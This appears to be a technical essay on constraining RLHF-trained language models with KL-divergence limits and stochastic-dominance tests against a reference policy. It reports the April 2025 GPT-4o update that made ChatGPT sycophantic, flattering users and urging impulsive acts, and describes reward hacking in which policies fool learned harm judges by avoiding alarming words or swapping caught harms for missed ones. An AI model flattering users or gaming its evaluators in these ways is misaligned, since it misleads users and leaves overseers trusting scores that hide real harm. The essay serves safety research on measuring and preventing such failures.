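Dominance also doesn't limit how unfamiliar the new behavior can be. Policy Q from the earlier example passed the test despite replacing nearly all of the reference's responses. Developers usually choose and check their measures using responses like those existing models give. The further a policy moves from those responses, the less reason developers have to think the measures still cover everything important.

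### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT shows how a model can improve on the qualities its developer measures while getting worse in another way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

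Before the release, OpenAI had run several kinds of tests:

- Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, on topics such as suicide and health.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which suggested that they liked it.
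- Expert testers talked with the model at length. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

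These were not formal dominance tests, and OpenAI did not publish the score distributions. But a stricter comparison on the same measures would probably have missed the problem too, because sycophancy may have raised some of the scores. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favor agreeable responses, and it used this kind of feedback in both training and approving the model. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training reward, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

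A KL measurement might have shown how much the update changed the model's replies, but not whether it made them better or worse. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The new tests cover one problem that its measures missed, and the second change lets people act on problems that no test covers.

### A score that can be fooled

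Even when developers measure the right kind of harm, they usually rely on a learned model to score it. Dominance depends only on how the scores rank responses, so doubling every score or adding 5 to it doesn't affect whether one policy dominates another. Errors that put responses in the wrong order are more serious.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. For example, when a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the response said the character would need a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The cost model scored this response as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues then had human experts review responses to 1,000 prompts, and the experts confirmed that at least 714 were safe. The cost model had marked only 94 as safe, and 8 of those were unsafe.

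A policy trained against such a cost model could lower its costs at every quantile by avoiding alarming words, without making its answers any less harmful. This need not happen in practice, since human annotators in the original Safe RLHF experiment confirmed a large fall in harmful responses. Pandit and colleagues were also promoting their own cost model, which they had trained to follow the same strict definition of safety they used for labeling.

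In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to the harm a judge misses when a policy trains on the judge's verdicts. They used Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On a test set with human labels, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses with at least 93% confidence, and it never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence.

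They then used Jev's verdicts to train Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the reward was the probability that a response was safe, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In two other runs, they converted the probability to a pass or a fail, and such responses became more common, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points of all responses to harmful prompts. Meanwhile, the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded fell from 29% before training to 16 or 17%, so training would have seemed successful judging by the benchmark alone.

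A pass-or-fail score has only one useful threshold, so dominance only requires the learned policy to fail no more often than the reference. A policy meets this requirement if it replaces each harmful answer that the judge, Jev, catches with one that Jev misses. Using Jev's probability as the score adds thresholds but doesn't remove the problem, since harmful answers that Jev confidently passes still get some of the best scores.

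The size of the increase is uncertain. Lee and colleagues counted harmful responses with another model, Qwen3Guard. Two human annotators checked responses from two of the other runs. Of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged but Jev had confidently passed, they judged only 13% harmful. The annotators also often disagreed with each other.

Adding a second judge may not help much, because judges tend to miss the same things. The audit found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one.

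An improvement in the score can even be a sign of reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained on imperfect rewards with the supervised models they started from. In some settings, the trained model's responses that scored higher than the supervised model's were more likely to be hacks than its responses overall.

### A reference that is not safe enough

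If the reference model is harmful, a policy can meet a dominance requirement and still be harmful. In the RAD experiments, the cost model judged 55% of the reference's responses safe. A new policy that gave unsafe responses 45% of the time would meet the requirement at the threshold between safe and unsafe. RAD also uses κ to require an improvement, but the amount is still relative to the reference.

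A KL penalty has the same weakness, since it keeps the learned policy close to the same unsafe model. It also penalizes the policy for improving, though the penalty is small for a harm this common. A policy can remove every unsafe response with a divergence of log(1/0.55), or about 0.6 nats, which subtracts 0.06 points of reward at β = 0.1.

Dominance has a practical advantage over a KL limit, because the test uses only the reference's outcome distribution and a developer can replace that distribution with any target. The target might allow 1% of responses to be harmful and 0.01% to be severely harmful, even if no existing model does so well. A developer can't tighten a KL limit this way, because it needs a complete policy that assigns a probability to every response.

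Dominance also compares only rates, so it doesn't account for how often people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million harm occurs about 1,000 times daily. If a more useful model attracts ten times as many queries at the same rate of harm, the number of harms rises tenfold, but the result of the dominance test doesn't change.

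### Gains on common prompts, losses on rare ones

A developer usually pools the outcomes from many prompts before comparing two policies. Chittepu and colleagues do this in RAD, where each cost comes from a randomly drawn prompt and a response to it. Improvements on one kind of prompt can then make up for deterioration on another. Suppose users send only two prompts, and a response is either harmful or harmless:

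| | Share of traffic | Harm under the reference | Harm under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| Prompt B | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Overall | 100% | 1.99% | 1.49% |

The new policy is less likely to cause harm overall, so it dominates the reference. But anyone who sends prompt B is 50 times as likely to get a harmful response as before. The new policy would pass the test even if every response to B were harmful, because its overall rate would then be 1.99%.

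Dominance prevents the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues describe, but fewer harms on one prompt can still offset more harms of the same severity on another. Their method, which counts only costs above zero, also allows this unless the average of those costs reaches zero.

The result also depends on the mix of prompts staying the same. If B grows from 1% of traffic to more than 2%, the new policy becomes more harmful than the reference overall. This is plausible because people may ask a model new kinds of questions as it improves.

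Lee and colleagues saw harm rise unevenly in the two runs with pass-or-fail rewards. On medical and mental-health prompts, the rate of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points. On all other prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, both within the margin of error. When Lee and colleagues used a second model, gpt-oss-120b, to count harm, they found no significant change on the health prompts, so this evidence is also tentative.

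A developer could require dominance on every prompt separately, but would then need to sample many responses to each one. Requiring dominance within groups of prompts, such as health questions, coding tasks and requests from children, is more realistic. Each group still needs enough samples of its own, and the requirement protects people only from deterioration that affects a whole group.

### How many samples it takes

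Developers never see an outcome distribution directly. They draw n responses, score them and calculate the share that score t or less, written F̂(t). The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, named after three statisticians, limits how far this measured curve can be from the true one:

P(the largest gap between F̂ and F exceeds ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(log 40 / 2n). With 10,000 independent samples, ε is about 0.0136, so we can be 95% confident that the entire true curve lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one.

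A dominance test compares two curves estimated from samples, so both contain sampling error. If the developer draws 10,000 samples from each policy and the measured curves coincide, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the new policy is no more than about 2.7 percentage points worse at any threshold. Making the confidence bands ten times narrower takes 100 times as many samples. Dividing each policy's 10,000 samples among 100 groups of prompts makes the band in each group ten times wider, or about 14 points on each side of the measured curve.

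The band has the same width everywhere, so it gives almost no information about rare disasters. Counting them directly works better. If a harm has probability p, the chance that n samples contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/p. A developer therefore needs about three million samples without a case to rule out a harm rate above one in a million with 95% confidence. If one case appears, the developer needs about 4.7 million samples in total.

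Proving that a new policy is no worse than the reference is harder still. If both cause the harm in one response per million on average, the new policy has only a 5% chance of producing three million samples without it, so it would nearly always fail that test despite being just as safe as the reference. An evaluator would need nearly 20 million samples from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new policy had doubled a one-in-a-million rate.

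Lee and colleagues paid $0.14 to have Jev score 4,324 items. At that rate, scoring three million responses would cost about $100, plus the cost of generating them. The judge's accuracy is a bigger obstacle. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would raise 300 false alarms in three million for people to review. A judge that misses a tenth of harmful responses could also make a sample seem less harmful than it is.

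### Why exact dominance needs a tolerance

No number of samples can establish exact dominance for outcomes on a continuous scale, because rarer outcomes, worse than any in the sample, could still be slightly more likely under the new policy. A statistical test that starts by assuming that dominance fails can therefore never reject that assumption if it includes the extreme tails. Davidson and Duclos (2013), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, recommend testing for dominance over a limited range of outcomes instead, which they describe as the only empirically useful form in many settings. This is a drawback for safety because the omitted outcomes include the most extreme harms.

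Another approach is to allow a small amount of violation. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, describe one such test, which divides the violation by the total difference between the two distributions:

violation ratio = ∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0)² dq / ∫₀¹ (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))² dq.

Higher values are better here. The ratio is 0 if the learned policy dominates the reference and 1 if the reference dominates the learned policy. The test accepts the learned policy if the ratio is below a chosen tolerance.

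A relative tolerance like this can be dangerous, because large gains elsewhere make a severe loss small relative to the total. Suppose the reference always produces outcomes worth 0. A new policy produces 20 in 90% of cases, 0 in 9.9% and −50 in 0.1%. The violation is 0.001 × 50² = 2.5 and the total is 0.9 × 20² + 2.5 = 362.5, so the ratio is about 0.7%. A tolerance of 1% would accept this policy, although it causes a severe harm that the reference never does.

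Nitsure and colleagues compared language models on about 5,000 samples and found that the quantile curves did not rank them clearly. They preferred second-order dominance, which requires one model's average over its worst fraction q of outcomes to be at least as high as the other's for every q. This is easier to satisfy than dominance at every quantile, because a better result at the bottom can make up for a worse one further up. It also accepts some policies that increase the chance of a moderately bad outcome.

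A fixed tolerance in percentage points avoids the problem with the ratio, but a tolerance of one point is far too loose for severe harms. The developer can set a different tolerance for each threshold and make it very small in the tail, but this again requires millions of samples. Tolerances also add up over a series of releases. If each comparison allows one extra percentage point of harm, ten releases can add ten points, whereas if each version exactly dominates the one before it, the last version dominates the first.

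### What KL measures without labels

KL divergence is much easier to measure than outcome dominance. It depends only on the two models' probabilities, so nobody has to define harm, collect labels or trust a judge. Every sampled response improves the estimate, whether or not it is harmful. For example, if the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities has a standard deviation of 5 nats, 10,000 responses give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05 nats.

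That estimate also supports a limit on the probability of every event, including harms absent from the sample, although the limit is weak for rare events. Finding no instance of a harm in three million responses supports a much stronger conclusion, but only about the harm the developer looked for.

Jones and colleagues use the model's probabilities to forecast specific harms too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular dangerous output, such as instructions for making a toxic gas. Even a query that the model normally refuses can have a small chance of producing that output. They found that if p is the probability for the riskiest query among n, then −log p tends to shrink as a power of n.

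For example, suppose −log p is 8 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 4 for the riskiest of 1,000. It halved when the number of queries grew tenfold, so the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 is 2. These values correspond to probabilities of 0.03%, 1.8% and 14%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in a test set.

Forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries were tested on larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning, but an error of a factor of ten is too large to show that one policy is no worse than another. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test set, and it requires someone to specify the dangerous output.

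### HC-RLHF: a safety test with a known error rate

High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (HC-RLHF), the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deals with part of the sampling problem. As in Safe RLHF, the goal is an average cost of at most τ, but HC-RLHF accepts a trained model only if there is strong enough evidence that the model meets this limit.

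HC-RLHF first divides the prompts into a training set and a safety set. During training, it uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The constant K depends on the number of samples and on δ, the chance of error the designer will accept. The researchers made K larger than an ordinary confidence interval requires. Training repeatedly checks the constraint on the same data, which can make a model look safer than it is. The extra margin makes the model more likely to pass the final test.

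That test uses the safety set, which plays no part in training. The program scores one response to each of m prompts and calculates an upper confidence limit on the true average cost:

upper limit = sample average + t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation in the sample and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the limit is at most τ, the program returns the trained model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

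The researchers used 4,000 safety prompts and δ = 0.1, which gives t ≈ 1.28. If the costs had a standard deviation of 10, the margin would be 1.28 × 10/√4,000, or about 0.2. With τ = 0, a model with a sample average of −0.3 would pass, but one with −0.1 would fail, even though that is below the limit. If the t-test's assumptions hold, the whole procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above τ. This does not mean that 90% of the model's responses are safe.

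To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 training examples each time. Every resulting model passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate set. By the same calculation as for clean samples, 30 successes out of 30 show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, which is just enough to confirm the promised 10%.

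They also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters once at each of five values of τ. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met the limits at 0, −4 and −7 but not at −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, a GPT model judged HC-RLHF's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. It also judged them more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. Some of the improvement in safety may come from the pessimistic constraint, which gives HC-RLHF a lower target for average cost than Safe RLHF has at the same τ.

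The guarantee covers only average cost, as scored by the cost model, for prompts like those in the safety set. The researchers acknowledge that it can fail if users later send different prompts or rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. It therefore has most of the same gaps as a dominance requirement, and because it limits only the average, individual responses can still exceed the limit.

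The t-test can also fail when a rare outcome is very costly. Suppose one response in 100,000 does $1 million in damage. This adds $10 to the average cost, but 96% of samples of 4,000 responses contain no such case. The sample average and standard deviation would then not reflect the danger, and an unsafe model could pass the test far more than 10% of the time. Real losses might vary this much, although a cost model's scores normally don't.

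Hoeffding's inequality is an alternative that does not assume a normal distribution, but it requires costs to stay within a known range and gives a wider margin. For costs between −20 and 50, with the same 4,000 prompts and δ, the margin is about 1.2 instead of 0.2.

When a model fails the safety test, its developer may keep using the base model. The proof counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition, so it doesn't show that the base model is safe.

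## Imposing closeness and dominance together

The reference policy satisfies both the KL limit and the dominance requirement, because its KL divergence from itself is zero and its outcome distribution is no worse than itself at any threshold. There is therefore always at least one acceptable policy, however tight the KL limit, but there may be none if the designer also requires an improvement over the reference.

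Policies better than the reference usually exist too. For example, tilting the reference exponentially toward higher measured value produces a policy that dominates it, and a weak enough tilt stays within any given positive KL budget.

### The best policy under both rules

Take a single prompt, and suppose that each response y has a definite measured value V(y), which can only be one of v₁ < v₂ < … < v_m. The designer wants the policy that maximizes

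E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) subject to F_π(v_k) ≤ F_ref(v_k) for k = 1, …, m − 1.

The top level needs no constraint because both cumulative probabilities equal 1 there.

F_π(v_k) is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when V(y) ≤ v_k and 0 otherwise. Each constraint therefore limits an average, just as Safe RLHF limits average cost, and we can handle it in the same way. Give constraint k a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0, and subtract λ_k from the reward of every response with value v_k or less. The total deduction depends only on the response's value, so we can write it as a function:

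u(v) = −(sum of λ_k over every k < m with v_k ≥ v).

Better outcomes fall under fewer of the thresholds, so u never decreases as v rises, and it is zero at the top level. The problem is now the ordinary KL-penalized one with r + u(V) in place of r, and the solution is again an exponential tilt:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp([r(y) + u(V(y))]/β) / Z.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives this formula for a KL penalty combined with any set of limits on average rewards. Dominance is the special case with one limit per threshold.

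The dominance rule acts as an extra reward u for better outcomes, which the designer does not choose. If the ordinary tilt already dominates the reference on V, every λ_k is zero and u disappears. Otherwise, u has a step just above each threshold where the ordinary reward would push too much probability down, and each step is just high enough to prevent this.

A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality, meaning that the learned policy is exactly as likely as the reference to end at or below that threshold. The thresholds with positive multipliers divide the outcomes into blocks. Each block keeps its total probability under the reference, and u is constant within it, so inside a block the policy is the reference tilted by the trained reward. The earlier limit of exp(R/β) on probability ratios, where R is the range of the trained rewards, therefore still holds.

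This block structure applies to one prompt. If the designer pools outcomes over many prompts, all prompts share the same u but each has its own Z, and harm can still move from one prompt to another.

### A three-response example

Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to an exploit that is actually the worst response, and let β = 1. The table compares the best policies under a KL penalty, a dominance requirement and both:

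| | Trained reward | Value | Reference | KL penalty only | Dominance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2 | 0 | 10% | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 60% | 28% | 0% | 38% |
| Good | 1 | 2 | 30% | 38% | 90% | 52% |
| Average trained reward | | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Average value | | | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.80 | 1.42 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | | | 0 | 0.30 | at least 0.99 | 0.11 |

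With the KL penalty alone, the weights are 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739 for the exploit, 0.6 for the ordinary response and 0.3 × e ≈ 0.815 for the good one. Dividing each by their total, 2.154, gives the probabilities in the table. The exploit becomes more than three times as common, and the average value falls.

Dominance requires the exploit to have probability at most 10%, and the exploit and the ordinary response together to have at most 70%. The KL-penalized policy violates only the first requirement. To fix this, we lower the exploit's reward until its probability is exactly 10%. The other two weights sum to 1.415 and must make up 90% of the total, so the exploit's weight must be 1.415/9 ≈ 0.157. Its adjusted reward is then log(0.157/0.1) ≈ 0.45, a deduction of about 1.55, so u(0) = −1.55 and u(1) = u(2) = 0. The ordinary and good responses share the remaining 90% in the ratio 0.6 to 0.815, the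 same ratio as without the constraint.

A stronger KL penalty is a poor substitute for the deduction. At β = 10, the exploit still rises to 11.6%, while the good response reaches only 31.5%.

With both rules in place, the size of the reward model's mistake also doesn't affect the policy. If the exploit scored 100 instead of 2, the deduction would grow to about 99.5 and the policy would not change. Under the KL penalty alone, nearly every response would be an exploit. This protection holds however wrong r is, but only if V is right about the exploit.

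### Utility functions as multipliers

Dominance compares the averages of non-decreasing utility functions, and u is one of these functions. When the constraints bind π, the optimization selects the u that measures how much they limit the objective.

Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński worked this out for general optimization problems. In *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, they showed that the multipliers for second-order dominance are non-decreasing, concave utility functions. They are concave because second-order dominance, which is weaker than first-order, only has to hold for people who dislike risk. *Semi-infinite probabilistic optimization* (2004) extends the theory to first-order dominance, where the multipliers are non-decreasing and piecewise constant, like the staircase u above.

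According to *Semi-infinite probabilistic optimization*, the main difficulty in the first-order case is that the problem may not be convex. In a non-convex problem, a mixture of two acceptable decisions may be unacceptable, and a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This difficulty does not arise for a policy over a finite list of responses. There, F_π(t) is a sum of response probabilities, so any mixture of two policies that dominate the reference also dominates it, and the KL penalty makes the best policy unique. The difficulty returns when the designer adjusts a neural network's parameters instead of setting the probabilities directly.

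*Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes the multipliers as an adversary. Given a decision, the adversary picks the utility function under which it compares worst with the reference, and the optimizer improves the decision against that function. If some utility function favors the reference, the adversary can scale that function up without limit, so only a decision that dominates the reference avoids an unlimited penalty.

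### Training toward the combined optimum

The derivation suggests a training rule that keeps one multiplier per threshold, raises it while the learned policy is more likely than the reference to end at or below that threshold, and otherwise lowers it toward zero. In the example, the exploit's multiplier would start at zero, rise while exploits made up more than 10% of responses, and settle at 1.55.

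Dai, Xue and colleagues use a related method for problems in finance and supply chains. At each step, they sample outcomes from the current decision and the reference, find the thresholds where the decision does worse than the reference, and build a utility function with steps at those thresholds. They then smooth the steps so they can compute a gradient. This takes much less computation than the standard approach, in which the number of extra variables grows with the square of the number of outcome levels.

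To keep the search manageable, they limit how large the utility function can be, which relaxes the original problem. In the three-response example, if a similar limit made the largest possible deduction 1 instead of 1.55, exploits would still make up 16% of responses.

Li and colleagues point out that multipliers can also fail to settle. When a policy and its multipliers update in turn, they can circle around the solution. Only their average over training then comes close to it, but developers deploy the last version of a model. Li and colleagues propose predicting the next update and correcting for it. They prove that this converges when the trainer can set every response's probability freely. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the solution, with a gap that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. The policy may therefore still slightly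 violate dominance.

For tasks with many steps, Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, use the occupancy measure. The long-run share of steps with reward below a given level is a sum of occupancies, so dominance constraints are linear in the occupancy measure too. They work mainly with second-order dominance, and their multipliers are again concave utility functions, applied to each step's reward. However, their constraint compares the rewards of individual steps, so a hundred bad steps in a row count the same as a hundred spread over a year, even if only the consecutive ones would ruin someone.

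### What each rule covers

Dominance controls only the outcomes that V measures. In the "dominance only" column, the policy gives good responses 90% of the time, but nothing determines which ones. If one of them contains a privacy leak that V misses, the policy could give that response 90% of the time and still satisfy dominance.

The KL limit constrains the leak even if no one has identified it, but only loosely. The policy under both rules is 0.11 nats from the reference. That distance alone would allow a hidden flaw in 1% of the reference's responses to affect up to 8.5% of the new policy's, and a flaw in one in a million to affect up to 1.3%.

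At the exact optimum, the protection is much better than these figures suggest. No response in the example becomes more than 1.73 times as likely, so no hidden flaw can either. But developers who only measure a trained network's KL divergence cannot rely on this limit, because training may not reach the optimum.

Neither rule requires a known fault in the reference to become rarer. A designer who wants that has to demand an improvement.

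### When a demanded improvement exceeds the KL budget

Suppose the designer wants the average cost to fall by κ. If cost is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference, the bound that Mroueh uses says that a divergence of d can change the average by at most σ√(2d). Solving for d gives the least divergence that could be enough:

d ≥ κ²/(2σ²).

With σ = 10 and κ = 10, the minimum is 0.5 nats. A policy within a budget of 0.1 nats can lower the average by at most 4.5, so it cannot meet the demand, whatever algorithm the designer uses. Doubling κ to 20 or halving σ to 5 raises the minimum to 2 nats.

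If costs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a tilt toward lower cost reaches this minimum. It lowers every quantile by κ, so it also dominates the reference. More generally, among policies that lower the average cost by κ, a tilt on cost has the smallest KL divergence and always dominates the reference on cost. Requiring dominance therefore never raises the minimum divergence for a given fall in average cost, so any conflict with the KL budget comes from the size of κ.

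If costs are normally distributed, the minimum budget of 0.5 nats leaves no room to make the model more helpful, because the tilt on cost is the only policy that meets the demand within that budget. If the helpfulness reward is also normally distributed and independent of cost, a budget of 1 nat leaves another 0.5 nats, enough to raise the average reward by one standard deviation.

A designer who demands more improvement on measured harms needs a larger KL budget, which weakens the protection against harms that nobody measured. A limit of 0.5 nats already allows a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy to happen 5% of the time.

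If no policy within a hard KL budget can achieve κ, the multiplier on the improvement constraint keeps rising. With a KL penalty instead, training can still satisfy the constraint, but the divergence grows as large as that requires. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 0.5 nats subtracts only 0.05 points of reward, so the penalty would hardly discourage it.

### How RAD combines them

RAD already includes a KL penalty, and its training bonus is a staircase like u. But the bonus has steps only at quantiles where the policy is better than the reference, whereas the combined optimum needs steps where the policy would otherwise become worse than the reference.

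RAD's results do not show how much the KL penalty contributed, because Chittepu and colleagues set β to 0.1 for both RAD and Safe RLHF and varied the quantile weights instead. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separated the effects of the KL penalty and the dominance rule in a language model. A convincing experiment would train the same model with neither rule, with each alone and with both, then measure a harm that the cost model was never trained to detect. For now, the case for combining the rules is mainly mathematical.

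### Trust regions and average reward

An older family of methods uses a KL limit to guarantee results that are no worse, but only on average. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits how far each update may move from the current policy and relies on estimates of advantage. An action's advantage is how much more reward the current policy would collect, on average, by taking that action first instead of acting as usual.

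To predict the effect of an update, TRPO averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the current policy visits. This prediction contains an error, because the new policy will visit somewhat different states. The theorem that *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates bounds the error:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² · D²,

where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, γ is the discount factor and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in any state. By Pinsker's inequality, D² is at most half the largest KL divergence. If the predicted gain exceeds the error term, the new policy's average reward must be higher than the current one's.

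In TRPO, the advantages show which changes to the policy should improve it, and the KL limit keeps the predicted improvement accurate enough to trust. TRPO's guarantee applies to the reward it trains on. It is therefore compatible with the result of Laidlaw and colleagues that penalties on action distributions cannot rule out reward hacking, because their result concerns a true value that the designer cannot see. Even on the training reward, an update that raises the average can make the worst outcomes more common.

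TRPO also measures closeness to the latest policy instead of a fixed reference, so a long series of updates can move the policy arbitrarily far from where it started, though the final policy is still at least as good on average as the first.

The guarantee is very weak for language models. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that the guarantee permits a total variation distance of at most (1 − γ)/(8γ). At γ = 0.99, an update can change the probability of any set of actions by only about 0.13 percentage points. Language-model training usually sets γ = 1, which permits no change at all. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives versions for finite-length responses, in which the number of tokens plays roughly the role of 1/(1 − γ).

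Long responses are still a problem because the classical error bound grows with the square of the length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound of 1,677 for a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token and a maximum reward of 1. Even at 100 tokens, the bound would be about 1, as large as the maximum reward. The paper leaves out of each update any whole response that contains a token outside the trust region, which makes a useful guarantee possible again.

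Constrained policy optimization (Achiam et al., 2017) requires each policy update to keep average cost within a limit. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) applies the same idea to catastrophic failures, such as a robot falling over. The cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the probability of failure. With only two outcomes, capping that probability at the reference policy's failure rate is a dominance requirement. With more outcome levels, a designer could add one such limit per threshold.

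They prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after an update exceeds the chosen limit by no more than a few error terms. One of these is

√(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the KL limit on the update and ε_C is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has on the failure cost in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.0001 and ε_C = 0.01, this term is 1.4, which is useless as a bound on a probability. To compensate, Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a network that deliberately overestimates the danger of each action, and the agent resamples actions that look too risky. In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods. The practical benefit was therefore much greater than the bound alone would suggest.

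### Testing for dominance and falling back to the reference

A developer can train under a KL limit and test for dominance afterward, instead of enforcing it during training. The developer samples responses from both policies on fresh prompts and compares how often their outcomes fall at or below each of several thresholds. If the evidence shows that the learned policy is no more than a set tolerance worse than the reference at every threshold, the developer deploys it. Otherwise, the developer keeps the reference.

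HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, has almost this form, and its training problem includes a KL limit. But its test compares average cost with a fixed limit, which the base model may exceed. Testing for dominance over the reference works better when the reference is the fallback, since the reference always passes a comparison with itself. The developer then deploys a policy worse than the tolerance allows only if the test wrongly passes it.

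Testing several thresholds doesn't increase this risk. Suppose the test at each threshold has a 5% chance of passing a policy that is too harmful at that threshold. A bad policy must pass at every threshold, including the one where it is too harmful, so its overall chance of passing is still at most 5%. The risk grows when a developer tests many policies. If a developer tests 20 bad policies on separate samples, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

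The all-or-nothing choice is also wasteful, because a policy partway between the two might pass. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe reference to decide how far to move toward an optimized policy. They choose a cap on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The resulting policy ranges from the reference at a very low cap to the optimized policy at a very high one. Because they know both policies' probabilities, they can estimate the loss at each cap by reweighting outcomes the reference has already produced, without deploying a new policy.

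Prinster and colleagues search from cautious to bold policies, add a safety margin, and accept a cap only if it and every more cautious cap they evaluated meet the limit. Choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favor policies whose risk the data happened to underestimate. They then sample from the chosen policy by rejecting some proposed responses, so the same two models can serve users with different risk tolerances without retraining.

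They tested the method on choosing experiments under safety constraints and on designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate risk limit sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that could not be made.

The guarantee covers the expected value of one bounded loss. If the loss is 1 for outcomes at or below some threshold and 0 otherwise, the guarantee limits the probability of those outcomes, but only at that threshold, whereas dominance compares the probabilities at every threshold. A designer could repeat the procedure for several thresholds and keep the lowest cap, though the proof would have to be extended to cover them all at once. The ratio cap would also restrict unmeasured harms, and when those harms are rare, it would restrict them much more tightly than a KL limit does.
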